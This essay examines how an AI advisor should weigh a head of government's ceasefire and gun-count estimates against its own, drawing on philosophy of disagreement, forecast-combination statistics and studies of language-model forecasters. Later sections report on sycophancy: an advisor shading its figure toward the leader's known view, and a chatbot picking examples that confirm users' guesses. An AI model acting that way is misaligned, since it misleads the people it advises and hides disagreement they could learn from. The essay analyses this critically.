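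Both diners could see the bill, but a president may have seen something his advisor has not. If he says the ceasefire is holding while both armies are announcing new offensives, he is like the friend who says $450, and the advisor should tell him what has happened. If he says the opposing commander will lose his job by Friday, he may have heard it from the man who is about to dismiss the commander, even though the claim may sound just as absurd and nothing in the advisor's reports hints at it. Before discounting such a remark, the advisor should check how often it has found the president's views absurd and how often he was wrong in those cases.

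### Better informed or better at judging

A disagreement between a president and an advisor is informative even when they have different evidence, such as phone calls that only the president knows about and field reports that only the advisor has read. Christensen thinks that if you and a friend poll different samples of voters, you should move substantially towards her result even if her sample is slightly smaller. Even Kelly thinks that when two generally reliable people disagree and neither knows the other's grounds, they should treat the two views even-handedly until they learn more.

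Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), distinguishes a *database expert*, who has more information than you, from an *analyst expert*, who is better at judging what the information supports. Elga similarly distinguishes deferring to a person's information from deferring to her judgment. The advisor should respond differently depending on whether the president offers information or judgment.

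If the leader's only advantage is better information, the advisor should ask for his facts and weigh them itself. It should rely on his track record only when those facts are secret.

If he is the better judge but lacks some of the advisor's evidence, his present opinion is the wrong one to adopt. Elga imagines a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You trust her judgment completely, so you should believe what she would believe if she knew. Write P for your probabilities, P′ for hers, H for the claim that it will rain and X for what you know and she doesn't. When she already has all your information, you should simply adopt her probability:

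P(H | she has P′) = P′(H).

When she lacks X, you should adopt the probability that she would give H if she learned X:

P(H | she has P′) = P′(H | X).

Suppose the president says 70%, but he has not seen this morning's images of guns returning to the front line and would say 40% if he had. An advisor that trusted his judgment completely should say 40%. It can get that figure by showing him the images and asking again.

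Hardly anyone deserves such complete trust. Elga observes that you might believe your forecaster when she is confident of snow, but you would not believe her if she were confident that it would rain eggplants.

### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strong form of deference. She argues that if you have good reason to think you will be right more often by believing what an authority believes than by working it out yourself, the authority's belief should replace your own reasons. Jennifer Lackey answers that you should instead weigh an expert's belief along with your other evidence.

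The case for replacement is that mixing a weaker judgment into a better one usually makes the better one worse. This is correct when the authority has already considered everything you know, but it can fail when you know something he doesn't. In the ceasefire example, the president's remark that the ceasefire will last has a likelihood ratio of 4. An advisor that used only his remark would start from even odds and reach 80%, while one that also used its own evidence would go from 30% to 63%. If that evidence and the ratio are sound, such ceasefires last 63% of the time, and the advisor that replaced its reasons gets a worse average Brier score, 0.261 against 0.233.

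Lackey also objects that if you set your own reasons aside, you can't use them to notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. A defender of replacement can reply that you may still use them to decide whether someone is an authority. But the first sign that a weather forecaster isn't one may be an absurd forecast, such as that it will rain eggplants, and you need your own beliefs about the weather to see what is wrong with it.

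Zagzebski modelled her account on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, in which a legitimate order replaces some of the reasons on which people would otherwise act. This is plausible for orders to act. If the president orders the monitors to stay, officials who would have withdrawn them have a reason to leave them in place. But an order to believe that the ceasefire will last would give those officials no new information about the two armies.

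The president's office gives him private information and command of troops, but leaders seldom reach office because of their record at forecasting ceasefires. In Hall's terms, holding office is some reason to treat him as a database expert but, by itself, hardly any reason to treat him as an analyst expert.

### What the views imply for the ceasefire

Suppose the president says 70% and the advisor says 30%, and both have read the same reports and know nothing else.

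| View | Estimate the advisor should give |
|---|---|
| Equal weight, if the president is a peer | about 50% |
| Total evidence, if the reports support 30% | between 30% and 50% |
| Total evidence, if the reports support 70% | between 50% and 70% |
| Steadfast, if the reports support 30% | 30% |
| Replacement, if the president is an authority on ceasefires | 70% |

Each of these figures depends on an assumption that the view does not establish. Elga says he has no substantive answer to how far one should trust a particular advisor, which he calls a huge and difficult question that differs from one subject to another. Christensen argues that you should move close to halfway toward the opinion of someone who is clearly your peer, and more than halfway toward that of someone slightly more reliable than you, but he does not say how much more. Kelly thinks there is no general answer to whether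 the original evidence or the opinions of peers should count for more.

In the original example the president said only that the ceasefire would last, so the advisor has no second number to average with its own. Elga's rule still applies, but to use it the advisor would need to know how often ceasefires last when it has said 30% and a president who may have private information has said they will. For that it needs a record of past forecasts, or at least a reasonable guess at what such a record would show, because reasoning about disagreement isn't enough to work out the frequency.

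## How much weight does forecasting theory give the leader's view?

Economists have long had a method for weighting forecasts by their past accuracy. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to decide how much weight to give it. They found that the combination could have a smaller average squared error than either set alone.

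### The best weight for two estimates

Their method is for quantities, and probabilities need different treatment. Suppose the president and the advisor each estimate how many guns the opposing army still has near the front. The advisor says 60 and the president says 80. Both are *unbiased*, meaning that neither guesses too high or too low on average. The *spread* of a forecaster's errors is the square root of the average squared error, and usually about two-thirds of the errors are smaller than the spread. The advisor's spread is 10 guns and the president's is 15.

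The weight also depends on whether the advisor and the president make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if knowing the advisor's error doesn't help you predict the president's, and 1 if the two errors rise and fall in exact proportion.

If the advisor moves a share w of the distance towards the president's figure, its new error is (1 − w) times its own old error plus w times his. Writing sa for the advisor's spread and sl for the leader's, the average squared error becomes

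(1 − w)²·sa² + w²·sl² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sa·sl.

As w changes, this traces a U-shaped curve. The lowest point is where the slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)·sa² + 2w·sl² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·sa·sl = 0.

Solving for w gives the best weight for the leader's view:

w = (sa² − r·sa·sl) / (sa² + sl² − 2r·sa·sl).

The leader's *warranted weight* is the share of the distance toward the leader's view that the advisor would move to make its estimates most accurate on average. The *given weight* is the share it actually moves. With spreads of 10 and 15, the warranted weight depends heavily on the correlation.

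| Correlation of errors | Warranted weight | Advisor's revised estimate | Spread of its errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 66 guns | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 63 guns | 9.8 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 60 guns | 10 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 55 guns | 9.8 |

The president's errors are 50% larger than the advisor's, but his view should still get nearly a third of the weight if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.5, including his view barely improves the forecast.

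### Why a good record may earn no weight

The warranted weight falls to zero when the correlation equals sa/sl, which here is 10/15. This can easily happen if an aide tells the president the advisor's figure and he adjusts it by a hunch unrelated to the real number of guns. If the hunches have a spread of about 11, his squared errors average 100 + 125 = 225, so his errors have a spread of 15 and a correlation of 0.67 with the advisor's. He will be within 15 guns of the truth about two times in three, which would look respectable to anyone who checked only his record. But the only information in his figure comes from the advisor, so moving towards it would only add error from his hunch.

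At still higher correlations, the weight on the president's estimate is negative, so the advisor should move away from it. This makes sense if whatever pushes the advisor's estimate too high pushes the president's even higher, because the gap between them then shows the direction of both errors. An advisor would need a very long record before telling a president that his higher estimate of the number of guns is a reason to lower the advisor's own.

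In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) distinguish a forecaster's *replacement advantage* from its *combination value*. The first is whether it is more accurate than the forecast you already have, and the second is whether adding it improves that forecast. Even a less accurate forecaster has combination value whenever its disagreements with the existing forecast help to predict that forecast's errors. The advisor could look back at the occasions when the president's count was 20 guns above its own. If the true number was on average 6 above the advisor's figure, the president's count deserved a weight of about 6/20, or 0.3. If the true number was on average the same as the advisor's figure, the president's count deserved no weight, even if it was often close to the truth.

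The formula also assumes that neither forecaster consistently overestimates or underestimates. If the president overestimates by 12 guns on average, the advisor should first subtract 12 from his 80 and then move 31% of the way from 60 to 68, which gives about 62 rather than 66. If the president always overcounts by exactly 12, his estimate is as informative as one that is always right, because the advisor can subtract the error. Bias is harder to correct when it depends on what the president wants. He may count too many guns when he is asking for a bigger defence budget and too few when he is defending the ceasefire. His errors might then average out to near zero but still be large in each situation, so the advisor would do better to keep a separate record for each.

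### Short track records

In practice, the advisor has to estimate the spreads and the correlation from past cases. Forecasters have repeatedly found that weights optimal for past data do worse on new data than a simple average, a result they call the *forecast combination puzzle*. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes a correction that makes these weights competitive again. Simple averages have also been popular outside research. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of the field, mentions that the Financial Times regularly reported them for economic forecasts.

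The example shows why averaging is hard to beat. If the president's errors are unrelated to the advisor's, giving each figure half the weight leaves a spread of 9.0, compared with 8.3 for the best possible weighting and 10 for the advisor alone. A weight estimated from a few past cases will also miss the president's ideal weight of 0.31, sometimes by more than equal weighting does. If the errors follow a bell curve and nobody's habits change, the estimated weight does better on average than equal weighting once the advisor has eight past cases. If the president's spread is 12 instead of 15, his ideal weight is 0.41. Equal weighting is then nearly as good as the ideal, and the advisor needs about 32 cases to beat it, but few heads of government make that many checkable forecasts of the same kind.

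Equal weighting is a worse default when the two forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the president's figure with the advisor's gives a spread of 10.9, so the advisor would do better to ignore the president's figure than to give it equal weight.

A compromise is to start with a weight that works for leaders in general and move towards the weight this leader's own record suggests as that record grows. Tiwari and colleagues do this for markets and crowds. If a source has n resolved forecasts, their method moves n/(n + 50) of the way from the general weight to the source's own. With ten resolved forecasts from this president, the advisor would move 10/60, or 17%, of the way. With 50, it would move halfway. Tiwari and colleagues fixed the 50 in advance, and a different subject might need a different number.

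### How people weigh advice

Jack Soll, a professor at Duke University, asks his students how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a large water bottle. According to Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, their answers range from $20 to $2,000 but average $70, and the right answer is $69. People tend to stay close to their own first guess even when averaging could help them. In experiments by the psychologist Ilan Yaniv and his colleagues, participants estimated quantities such as the dates of historical events, saw someone else's estimate and then gave a final answer. They typically moved about 30% of the way toward the other person's estimate. Yaniv attributed this to people knowing their own reasons but not the other person's.

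Soll and Richard Larrick looked at individual answers in 2009 and found that the 30% average was misleading. People often either kept their own estimate or moved to about the midpoint, so the average fell in between.

Accuracy depends on how consistently someone moves toward another person's estimate, as well as how far they move on average. Suppose two people are equally accurate and make unrelated errors. Averaging their estimates halves the average squared error. Someone who always moves 30% of the way gets 84% of that benefit. Someone who ignores the other person on 40% of questions and goes to the midpoint on the rest also moves 30% on average, but gets only 60% of the benefit. The average weight an AI advisor gives the president's view could hide the same inconsistency, since a model that moves 30% on average may be ignoring him on most questions and adopting his figure on the others.

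Moving 30% of the way toward another person's view is too little when that person is equally accurate. It would be almost exactly right for the advisor in the example, because the leader is less accurate and makes errors unrelated to the advisor's.

### Averaging probabilities or multiplying odds

Suppose the advisor gives the ceasefire a 30% chance and the president, instead of just saying that it will last, gives it 80%. The average is 55%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose multiplying instead. They call their rule *Upco*, from the title. If one person gives a probability of p and the other q, both should move to

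pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

In odds, this means multiplying the two together. The advisor's 3/7 times the president's 4 is 12/7, or 63%.

Easwaran and colleagues treat the rule as a shortcut to the full Bayesian calculation. The two give the same answer if the advisor thinks the president's chance of reporting a given probability is proportional to that probability when the ceasefire is going to last, and to one minus that probability when it isn't. The president is then four times as likely to say 80% if the ceasefire will last as if it will collapse, because 0.8/0.2 = 4.

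That likelihood ratio is right only if about half of such ceasefires last. If only 25% do, the odds before anyone looks at the details are 1/3. The president's odds of 4 are twelve times that, so his evidence must be much stronger than it first appeared. The advisor's odds of 3/7 are 9/7 times the starting odds, so its own evidence is mildly encouraging too. Together they give

1/3 × 9/7 × 12 = 36/7, which as a probability is 84%.

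More generally, the combined odds are the advisor's odds times the leader's odds, divided by the odds at the base rate.

| Share of such ceasefires that last | Averaging | Multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55% | 84% |
| 50% | 55% | 63% |
| 75% | 55% | 36% |

In the top row the advisor ends up more confident than the president, although it started at 30%. Easwaran and colleagues call this *synergy* and defend it with an example from Christensen. A doctor is 97% sure that a dose is right, and an equally good colleague who worked it out independently is 96% sure. The doctor should become more confident, but averaging the two figures would make her slightly less confident. The president likewise reached 80% without the advisor's encouraging evidence, so adding it should raise the estimate.

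This conclusion depends on three demanding assumptions. Both forecasters have to be *calibrated*, so that, for example, about 80% of the ceasefires the president rates as 80% likely to last do last. They have to start from the same base rate. Their evidence also has to be independent given the outcome, which means that among ceasefires that last, a high figure from the president doesn't make a high figure from the advisor more likely, and the same is true among ceasefires that collapse.

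An optimistic president isn't calibrated, but the advisor can correct for this if it knows what probability he gives when he has no information. Easwaran and colleagues call this his break-even point, and illustrate it with a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about his team. Suppose the president says 70% by default and half of such ceasefires last. If he now says 80%, the likelihood ratio is his new odds divided by his default odds, which is only 4 ÷ (7/3) = 12/7, and the advisor should move from 30% to 42%.

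The break-even point can also be the advisor's own estimate. If the president read the advisor's whole analysis, accepted its 30% and then took a phone call that moved him to 80%, his figure already includes everything the advisor knows. Dividing by the advisor's odds removes the repetition:

3/7 × 4 ÷ 3/7 = 4.

The advisor should then say 80%, provided it trusts his reading of the call.

Multiplying the odds can also go wrong when nobody could know the answer. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people draw a coin that is either fair or lands heads two times in three. They have separate evidence about which kind it is, and each gives heads a 60% chance. Multiplying their odds on heads gives 69%, which is higher than the chance of heads with either coin. Easwaran and colleagues recommend multiplying the odds on which coin it is and then working out the chance of heads, which gives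 63%. A ceasefire may also depend on incidents that have not happened yet. If even the most promising ceasefires last only two times in three, agreement between the president and the advisor should not push the estimate above 67%.

### Evidence counted twice

Averaging 30% and 70% before accounting for an artillery pullback gave 80%, while averaging after gave 77%. Multiplying odds can widen this gap. Combining the two estimates first still gives 80%, but if the advisor and the president each account for the pullback first, multiplying their odds gives 94%, because the pullback counts twice. Easwaran and colleagues show that the order stops mattering if only the advisor updates on the pullback.

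For opinions that partly overlap, Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising each person's odds to a power below 1. If five people's opinions are worth those of three independent people, the power is 3/5. Suppose the president, his defence minister and his chief of staff all say 80%, and half of such ceasefires last. If their opinions are worth those of two independent people, the power is 2/3, their combined ratio is 4² = 16, and the advisor moves from 30% to 87%. It would move to 63% if all three were repeating a briefing it hadn't seen, and to 96% if their views were independent. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula can handle such correlations in general, so someone still has to judge how much the opinions overlap.

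*Extremizing* starts from the average forecast and pushes it away from 50%, because each forecaster, knowing that some of the evidence is missing, sensibly stays nearer 50% than someone who had all of it would. A version that Ville Satopää and co-authors proposed in 2014 averages the logarithms of the odds and then multiplies the result by a number above 1, estimated from past forecasts. Suppose the advisor says 70% and the president 80%. Averaging the logarithms gives 75%, which is reasonable if they have the same information. Doubling that average gives 90%, the same as multiplying their odds, which is right if their information is entirely separate and half of such ceasefires last. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives 84%.

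Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, estimate the overlap by asking each person for a best estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's. People who know what is in the common briefing expect others to rely on it, so their guesses about others lean towards the shared information. Suppose a group of officials put the number of guns at 70 on average but expect the others to say 65. The gap suggests that their private information supports a higher number and that the plain average gives it too little weight. The simplest version of the method, the *minimal pivot*, adds the gap of 5 to the average, raising it to 75.

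*Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (Palley) reports three experiments in which the minimal pivot could do significantly better than the crowd average. The pivot was less effective when the true answer was near the end of the scale, as Palley and Soll found with coins that almost always landed the same way. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a stronger correction.

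These methods are for crowds, because one person's guess about what others think is too unreliable to use in a calculation. But an advisor could still learn something by asking a president what he expects other readers of the briefing to say. If he estimates 80 guns and expects them to say 60, he probably has something of his own to add. If he expects them to say 80 too, he may just be repeating the briefing.

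### Language models that see other people's forecasts

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how language models revise their forecasts. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the 31 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament, on subjects from Middle East conflict to interest rates. They asked each model for a forecast, gave it the human participants' median forecast, and asked it to forecast again. They repeated this three times for each question.

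| Average Brier score (lower is better) | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| After seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Simple average of first forecast and human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both models improved after seeing the human median, but both would have done slightly better by averaging it with their first forecast. They moved further when they had started further from the median, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the gap and the revision. This doesn't show that they judged when the crowd was likely to be right, because a model that always moved a fixed share of the way would produce the same pattern. The second prompt also told the models that a single forecaster can rarely beat a crowd, though it warned them not to rely on the crowd too much. The study didn't test models that reconsidered without seeing the median, so some of the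 improvement may have come from having a second try.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) criticised the same study for comparing human and model crowds on a small number of questions. The study had found no significant difference between them. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability, have been harder for models to match. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average forecast of several models had about twice the market's Brier score. Markets are probably harder to match because traders can react to news and to each other, while the tournament's median came from separate judgments by generalists.

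Alur, Stadie and colleagues tested what happens when a model sees a market price in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). Their results on one set of questions show that the same information can be more or less useful to a model depending on what else it knows.

| Source of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without web search | 0.116 |
| Model without web search, shown the price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
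| Model with web search | 0.085 |
| Model with web search, shown the price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model's forecasts improved when it saw the market price, but it gave the price too little weight and would have done better still by repeating it. With search, the model had enough information of its own to beat the market, and seeing the price improved its forecasts further. Likewise, an advisor that knows little about a subject may be wrong to keep its own view when a well-informed leader disagrees.

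Alur and colleagues also calculated the best fixed mixture of model and market. On a harder set of questions from heavily traded markets, it was about one-third model and two-thirds market. It scored 0.106, better than the market's 0.111 and the model's 0.126, so the less accurate forecaster still helped. On the set in the table, the best mixture was 87% model, with a wide margin of error. That figure may understate the market's value, because the model in that comparison scored 0.075, the same as the version that had already seen the price.

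How a prompt presents the other forecast can also matter. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets where people bet on whether certain words would come up in earnings calls. Models gave better-calibrated forecasts when the prompt presented the market probability as a baseline to evaluate, especially when the market was uncertain. Mixing the resulting forecast with the market probability improved predictions further.

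Tiwari and colleagues compared four language models with markets, crowds and statistical forecasts on 4,974 questions. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, which the researchers had corrected for past bias. Adding the models still improved the existing forecasts by 3.35%. In the combined forecasts, the models' total weight averaged 0.20 for the markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 for those with the most. If the same pattern holds for governments, an advisor should keep more of its own estimate when it disagrees with one official's hunch than when it disagrees with the pooled view of several agencies. But participation is only a rough guide to accuracy, and a single official may have seen the decisive report.

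In those tests the models made their forecasts without seeing the existing ones. When Tiwari and colleagues repeated the tests with the existing forecast in the prompt, the models' own forecasts became more accurate, and their Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098. But the models' forecasts also added less to the existing one. Their average distance from it shrank from 12.6 percentage points to 7.2, and the benefit of combining the two fell by 53%.

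Tiwari and colleagues say this fits increased imitation but does not prove that imitation alone caused the loss. The models were open-weight, had no web search, and forecast events that had already happened. A stronger advisor with its own sources might lose less. On a later set of 1,173 questions, adding the models produced a similar gain, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm the main result.

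Human forecasters show a similar effect. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes experiments on Estimize, a website that collects users' forecasts. The researchers restricted what randomly selected users could see. The users' independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus, and the site switched to a "blind" format in November 2015.

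## Which estimate should the leader be given?

When Tiwari and colleagues showed language models an existing forecast, the models became more accurate, but their forecasts added less to the existing one. An advisor that revises its estimate after hearing the president's view creates a similar problem for him. Suppose again that he gives the ceasefire an 80% chance of lasting, the advisor's independent estimate is 30%, and half of such ceasefires last. If both estimates are calibrated and based on independent evidence, the advisor multiplies their odds and reports 63%.

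The president may take this figure for a fresh opinion. If he combines it with his own view by the same rule, he gets

4 × 12/7 = 48/7, which as a probability is 87%.

The leader consulted an advisor that thought the ceasefire would probably collapse, and he became more confident that it would last. His own view counted twice, once in the advisor's revision and once in his. If the advisor had reported its original 30% estimate, he would have multiplied his odds of 4 to 1 by 3/7 and reached 63% himself.

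A president who starts at 80% will become more confident whenever the advisor's independent estimate is above 20%, because the revised estimate is then above 50%. If he then tells the advisor that he is at 87%, and it multiplies the odds again, it will reach 92%, although neither of them has learned anything since the first exchange. Averaging makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. Averaging his 80% with the advisor's independent estimate of 30% gives 55%, while averaging it with the revised estimate of 63% gives 71.5%.

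### What to report

If the advisor reports only its independent estimate, the president gets the one figure he could not have worked out from his own view, and it is quick to read. But he then has to combine it with his own estimate, and few presidents will do that by multiplying odds. If he moves 30% of the way towards the advisor's estimate, as people typically did in Yaniv's experiments, he reaches 65%, which is close to the right answer. If he ignores the advisor, he stays at 80%.

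The independent estimate can also be out of date. Suppose the president mentions that the opposing commander has pulled back his artillery, and the advisor confirms it. The advisor should then update its estimate to account for the pullback, leave out the president's confidence, and warn him that both their estimates may now be based partly on the same fact.

If the advisor reports only its revised estimate, a president who adopts it gets the best single figure without doing any arithmetic. The revised estimate is also the one to give an official who has to act and won't hear from the president. But if the advisor reports 63%, the president can't tell whether that figure already includes his view. An advisor that started at 30% and took account of his view would report 63%, and so would one that reached 63% by itself and ignored him. He should settle on 63% in the first case and 87% in the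 second.

The president could try to remove his own view from the figure, but he would need to know how much weight the advisor gave it. If the advisor gave his view a likelihood ratio of only 2, it would report 46%. A president who assumed a ratio of 4 would then calculate an independent estimate of 18% instead of the correct 30%. Reporting only the revised estimate also hides any capitulation, since nobody can see how far the advisor moved.

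The advisor can instead report both figures and the reason for the change. It might write: "The field reports support 30%. You put it at 80%, and if you have information I haven't seen, the two together support 63%. That figure already includes your view." The president can then see the disagreement and knows not to count his own view twice. If he has no information beyond the field reports, he can also tell the advisor that there is no reason to move to 63%.

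Two figures take longer to read than one, and the leader may misunderstand them. He might pick the one he prefers, or take the move to 63% as an admission that 30% was a mistake. In a briefing with forty forecasts, two figures and a reason for each would be tiresome. The advisor can save the leader's time by giving both only when the difference could change a decision. If he will keep the monitors as long as the ceasefire has at least a 25% chance, 30% and 63% lead to the same choice. If he requires at least 50%, the monitors stay only because his own view raised the estimate, and he ought to know that.

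When there is room for only one figure, the president should usually get the independent estimate, since he already has his own opinion.

### Exchanging estimates until they agree

If the president and the advisor kept telling each other their estimates, they should in theory end up agreeing. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same *prior* must have equal estimates once those estimates are *common knowledge*. Two people have the same prior if they would give the same probabilities when neither had any private information. Their estimates are common knowledge if both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

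To prove this, suppose it were common knowledge that the advisor gives the ceasefire a 30% chance of lasting and the president gives it 80%. Suppose also that this leaves 100 equally likely situations possible. The advisor's information sorts them into groups, and the advisor can't tell apart the situations within a group. It must say 30% in every group, or its estimate would not be common knowledge, so the ceasefire lasts in 30 of the 100 situations. The president's information sorts the same situations into different groups, and he must say 80% in every one, so the ceasefire lasts in 80 of them, which contradicts the first count.

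Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, there are four equally likely situations. The ceasefire lasts in situations 1 and 4 and collapses in 2 and 3. The advisor knows only whether the situation is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. The president would recognise situation 4 but can't tell 1, 2 and 3 apart.

The true situation is 1, so the advisor's estimate is 50% and the president's is 33%. Each can work out the other's estimate. But as far as the president knows, the situation could be 3, and then the advisor would not know whether the president's estimate was 33% or 100%. Their estimates are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

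Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two people can close such a gap just by telling each other their estimates. One person announces an estimate. The other works out what the first must have seen to arrive at it, then announces a revised estimate. They keep taking turns, and they eventually agree if they have the same prior and each could have learned only finitely many things. In the example, this takes four announcements.

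| Speaker | Estimate | What the listener can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 50% | Nothing, because the advisor would say 50% in any of the four situations |
| President | 33% | It isn't situation 4, or he would have said 100% |
| Advisor | 50% | It isn't situation 3, or the advisor would now say 0% |
| President | 50% | They agree |

The advisor gives the same figure twice, but the president learns something only the second time, because the advisor has now heard his 33% and kept its estimate. If the advisor had given in and answered 33%, they would have agreed sooner but on the wrong figure, because the president would not have learned that he could rule out situation 3.

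An advisor and a leader can also agree without having shared all the relevant information. Suppose a ceasefire will last only if both armies withdraw on the same day, and each is equally likely to choose Monday or Tuesday. The advisor knows one army's day and the president knows the other's. Both estimate a 50% chance that the ceasefire will last, and repeating that estimate would never change it, although telling each other the days would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, because different evidence usually leads to at least slightly different estimates. But a real president can hardly use the difference between 30% and 31% to work out which reports an advisor has read.

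A president and an AI advisor also fail to meet most of the theorem's conditions. They are unlikely to have the same prior, since one has spent thirty years in politics and the other learned from text. Aumann says that two people's estimates become common knowledge if they tell each other and trust each other, but a president may overstate his confidence during negotiations, and an advisor may tell him what he wants to hear. Each may also suspect the other of reasoning badly. Aumann mentions the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant.

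They also don't know how much evidence the other has. Aumann illustrates this with a coin that could have any bias, all equally likely. Two people toss it in private, and one then gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss while the other gives it 1/3. If they know that each tossed it once, they can infer that one saw heads and the other tails, and they should agree on 1/2. But someone who saw three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3. If the 2/3 comes from four tosses and the 1/3 from one, they should agree on about 57%. If the 2/3 comes from one toss and the 1/3 from four, they should agree on about 43%.

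In theory, further exchanges would bring them to agreement, but telling each other how many tosses they had made would be much quicker. An advisor's 30% could likewise come from one field report or forty, and the advisor should say which.

Someone who reads the exchange later may not be able to tell whether it was rational. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that any finite sequence of estimates could come from two perfectly rational people, unless someone states 0% or 100% and the next estimate is different. In one example, they agree on 25% for four announcements and then both switch to 75%. So nobody can prove from the figures alone that an advisor gave in when it went from 30% to 63%.

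### Advisors judged by the leader's own opinion

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that subordinates may tell their boss what he already thinks even if he wants the truth. In the model, as the blog post *Why Yes Men* describes it, a boss wants to know some quantity, which an employee can estimate more accurately by working harder. The boss has only a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, he can check the employee's answer only against that estimate, so he rewards the employee for coming close to it.

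This works as long as the employee knows nothing about the boss's opinion. His best guess at the boss's estimate is then his own best estimate of the truth, so careful work raises his earnings. But once he can learn something about the boss's opinion, he earns more by using it.

The gun counts from the forecasting example show how much this can matter. Suppose the advisor counts 60 guns, its errors have a spread of 10, and the president's have a spread of 15. An aide hints that the president thinks there are about 80. The hint's error, measured against the president's actual estimate, has a spread of 10, and the three errors are unrelated. An advisor aiming for the most accurate count would move 24% of the way towards the hint and say 65. An advisor rewarded for matching the president would move 76% of the way and say 75.

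If the president does think there are 80 guns and treats the 75 as an independent count, he will settle on about 77. If the advisor had reported its own estimate of 60, he would have settled on 66. Reporting 75 hides most of the disagreement between them, which he could have learned from. An employee in this position also spends time finding out what the boss thinks instead of working on the question itself.

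Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers have a reason to be honest, even though they then have less reason to work hard. He also expects conformity to lead to more centralized decisions. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

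A president has a simpler solution for the ceasefire, because he can wait 90 days and judge the advisor by what happened. Prendergast's problem is more serious for questions nobody will ever answer, such as whether the other side would have attacked if the president had withdrawn the monitors. It may also affect language models whose training rewards answers that users approve of.

The boss in this model should hide his opinion until the employee has reported. *Why Yes Men* points out that real bosses often give their opinion first, and suggests that they may want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. A minister who brings an AI advisor's forecast to the president could have the second motive. He looks better if the advisor agrees with him, so he may tell it his view before asking for the forecast.

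Advisors can also disagree too much. *Yes-Men and No-Men*, by Kim and Ryu, considers a person who receives an instruction and alone knows how accurate his own information is. He has a reason to follow the instruction, because it contains information, but he may defy it to look competent. In the gun-count example, an advisor whose errors have a spread of 10 should move 31% of the way towards the president's figure, while one with a spread of 30 should move 80%. Anyone who sees an advisor hold firm may therefore conclude that it is accurate, which gives an inaccurate advisor a reason to hold firm too.

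Leaders can have the same motive. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) finds that decision-makers who care about their reputation contradict other people's recommendations too often, and that some avoid asking for advice even when it is free. Advisors who care only about the outcome expect this and distort their recommendations to allow for it. Suppose an advisor expects the president to add 15 points to whatever it says, to show his independence. To leave him at 30%, it would have to say 15%, which would mislead anyone else who read it.

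### What agreeable advice does to decisions

A leader can count his own view twice even if the advisor gives him only examples and no estimate. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse what happens when a person tells a chatbot his belief, receives examples chosen to fit it, and treats them as independent evidence.

Suppose 100 people have the same evidence, which gives one explanation a 70% chance and another a 30% chance. Seventy of them propose the first explanation and 30 propose the second. If a chatbot then gives each person enough examples that match the explanation they proposed, each will become almost certain of it. The group's average belief in the first explanation is still 70%, so the group is no nearer the truth, but everyone is more certain. This can happen even to people who reason correctly, as long as they assume that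 the chatbot isn't selecting its examples to suit them.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to guess the rule behind them. In the original puzzle, people tended to guess too narrow a rule, such as even numbers in increasing order, and then test only sequences that fitted it. In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the next sequence.

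| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot was about as unhelpful as when Batista and Griffiths told it to confirm each guess. About five times as many people found the rule when they saw random sequences. Most people who saw them still failed, but they were much less sure of their wrong answers. More people in that group left before giving a final confidence rating, so the 57-point drop in confidence may not be exact.

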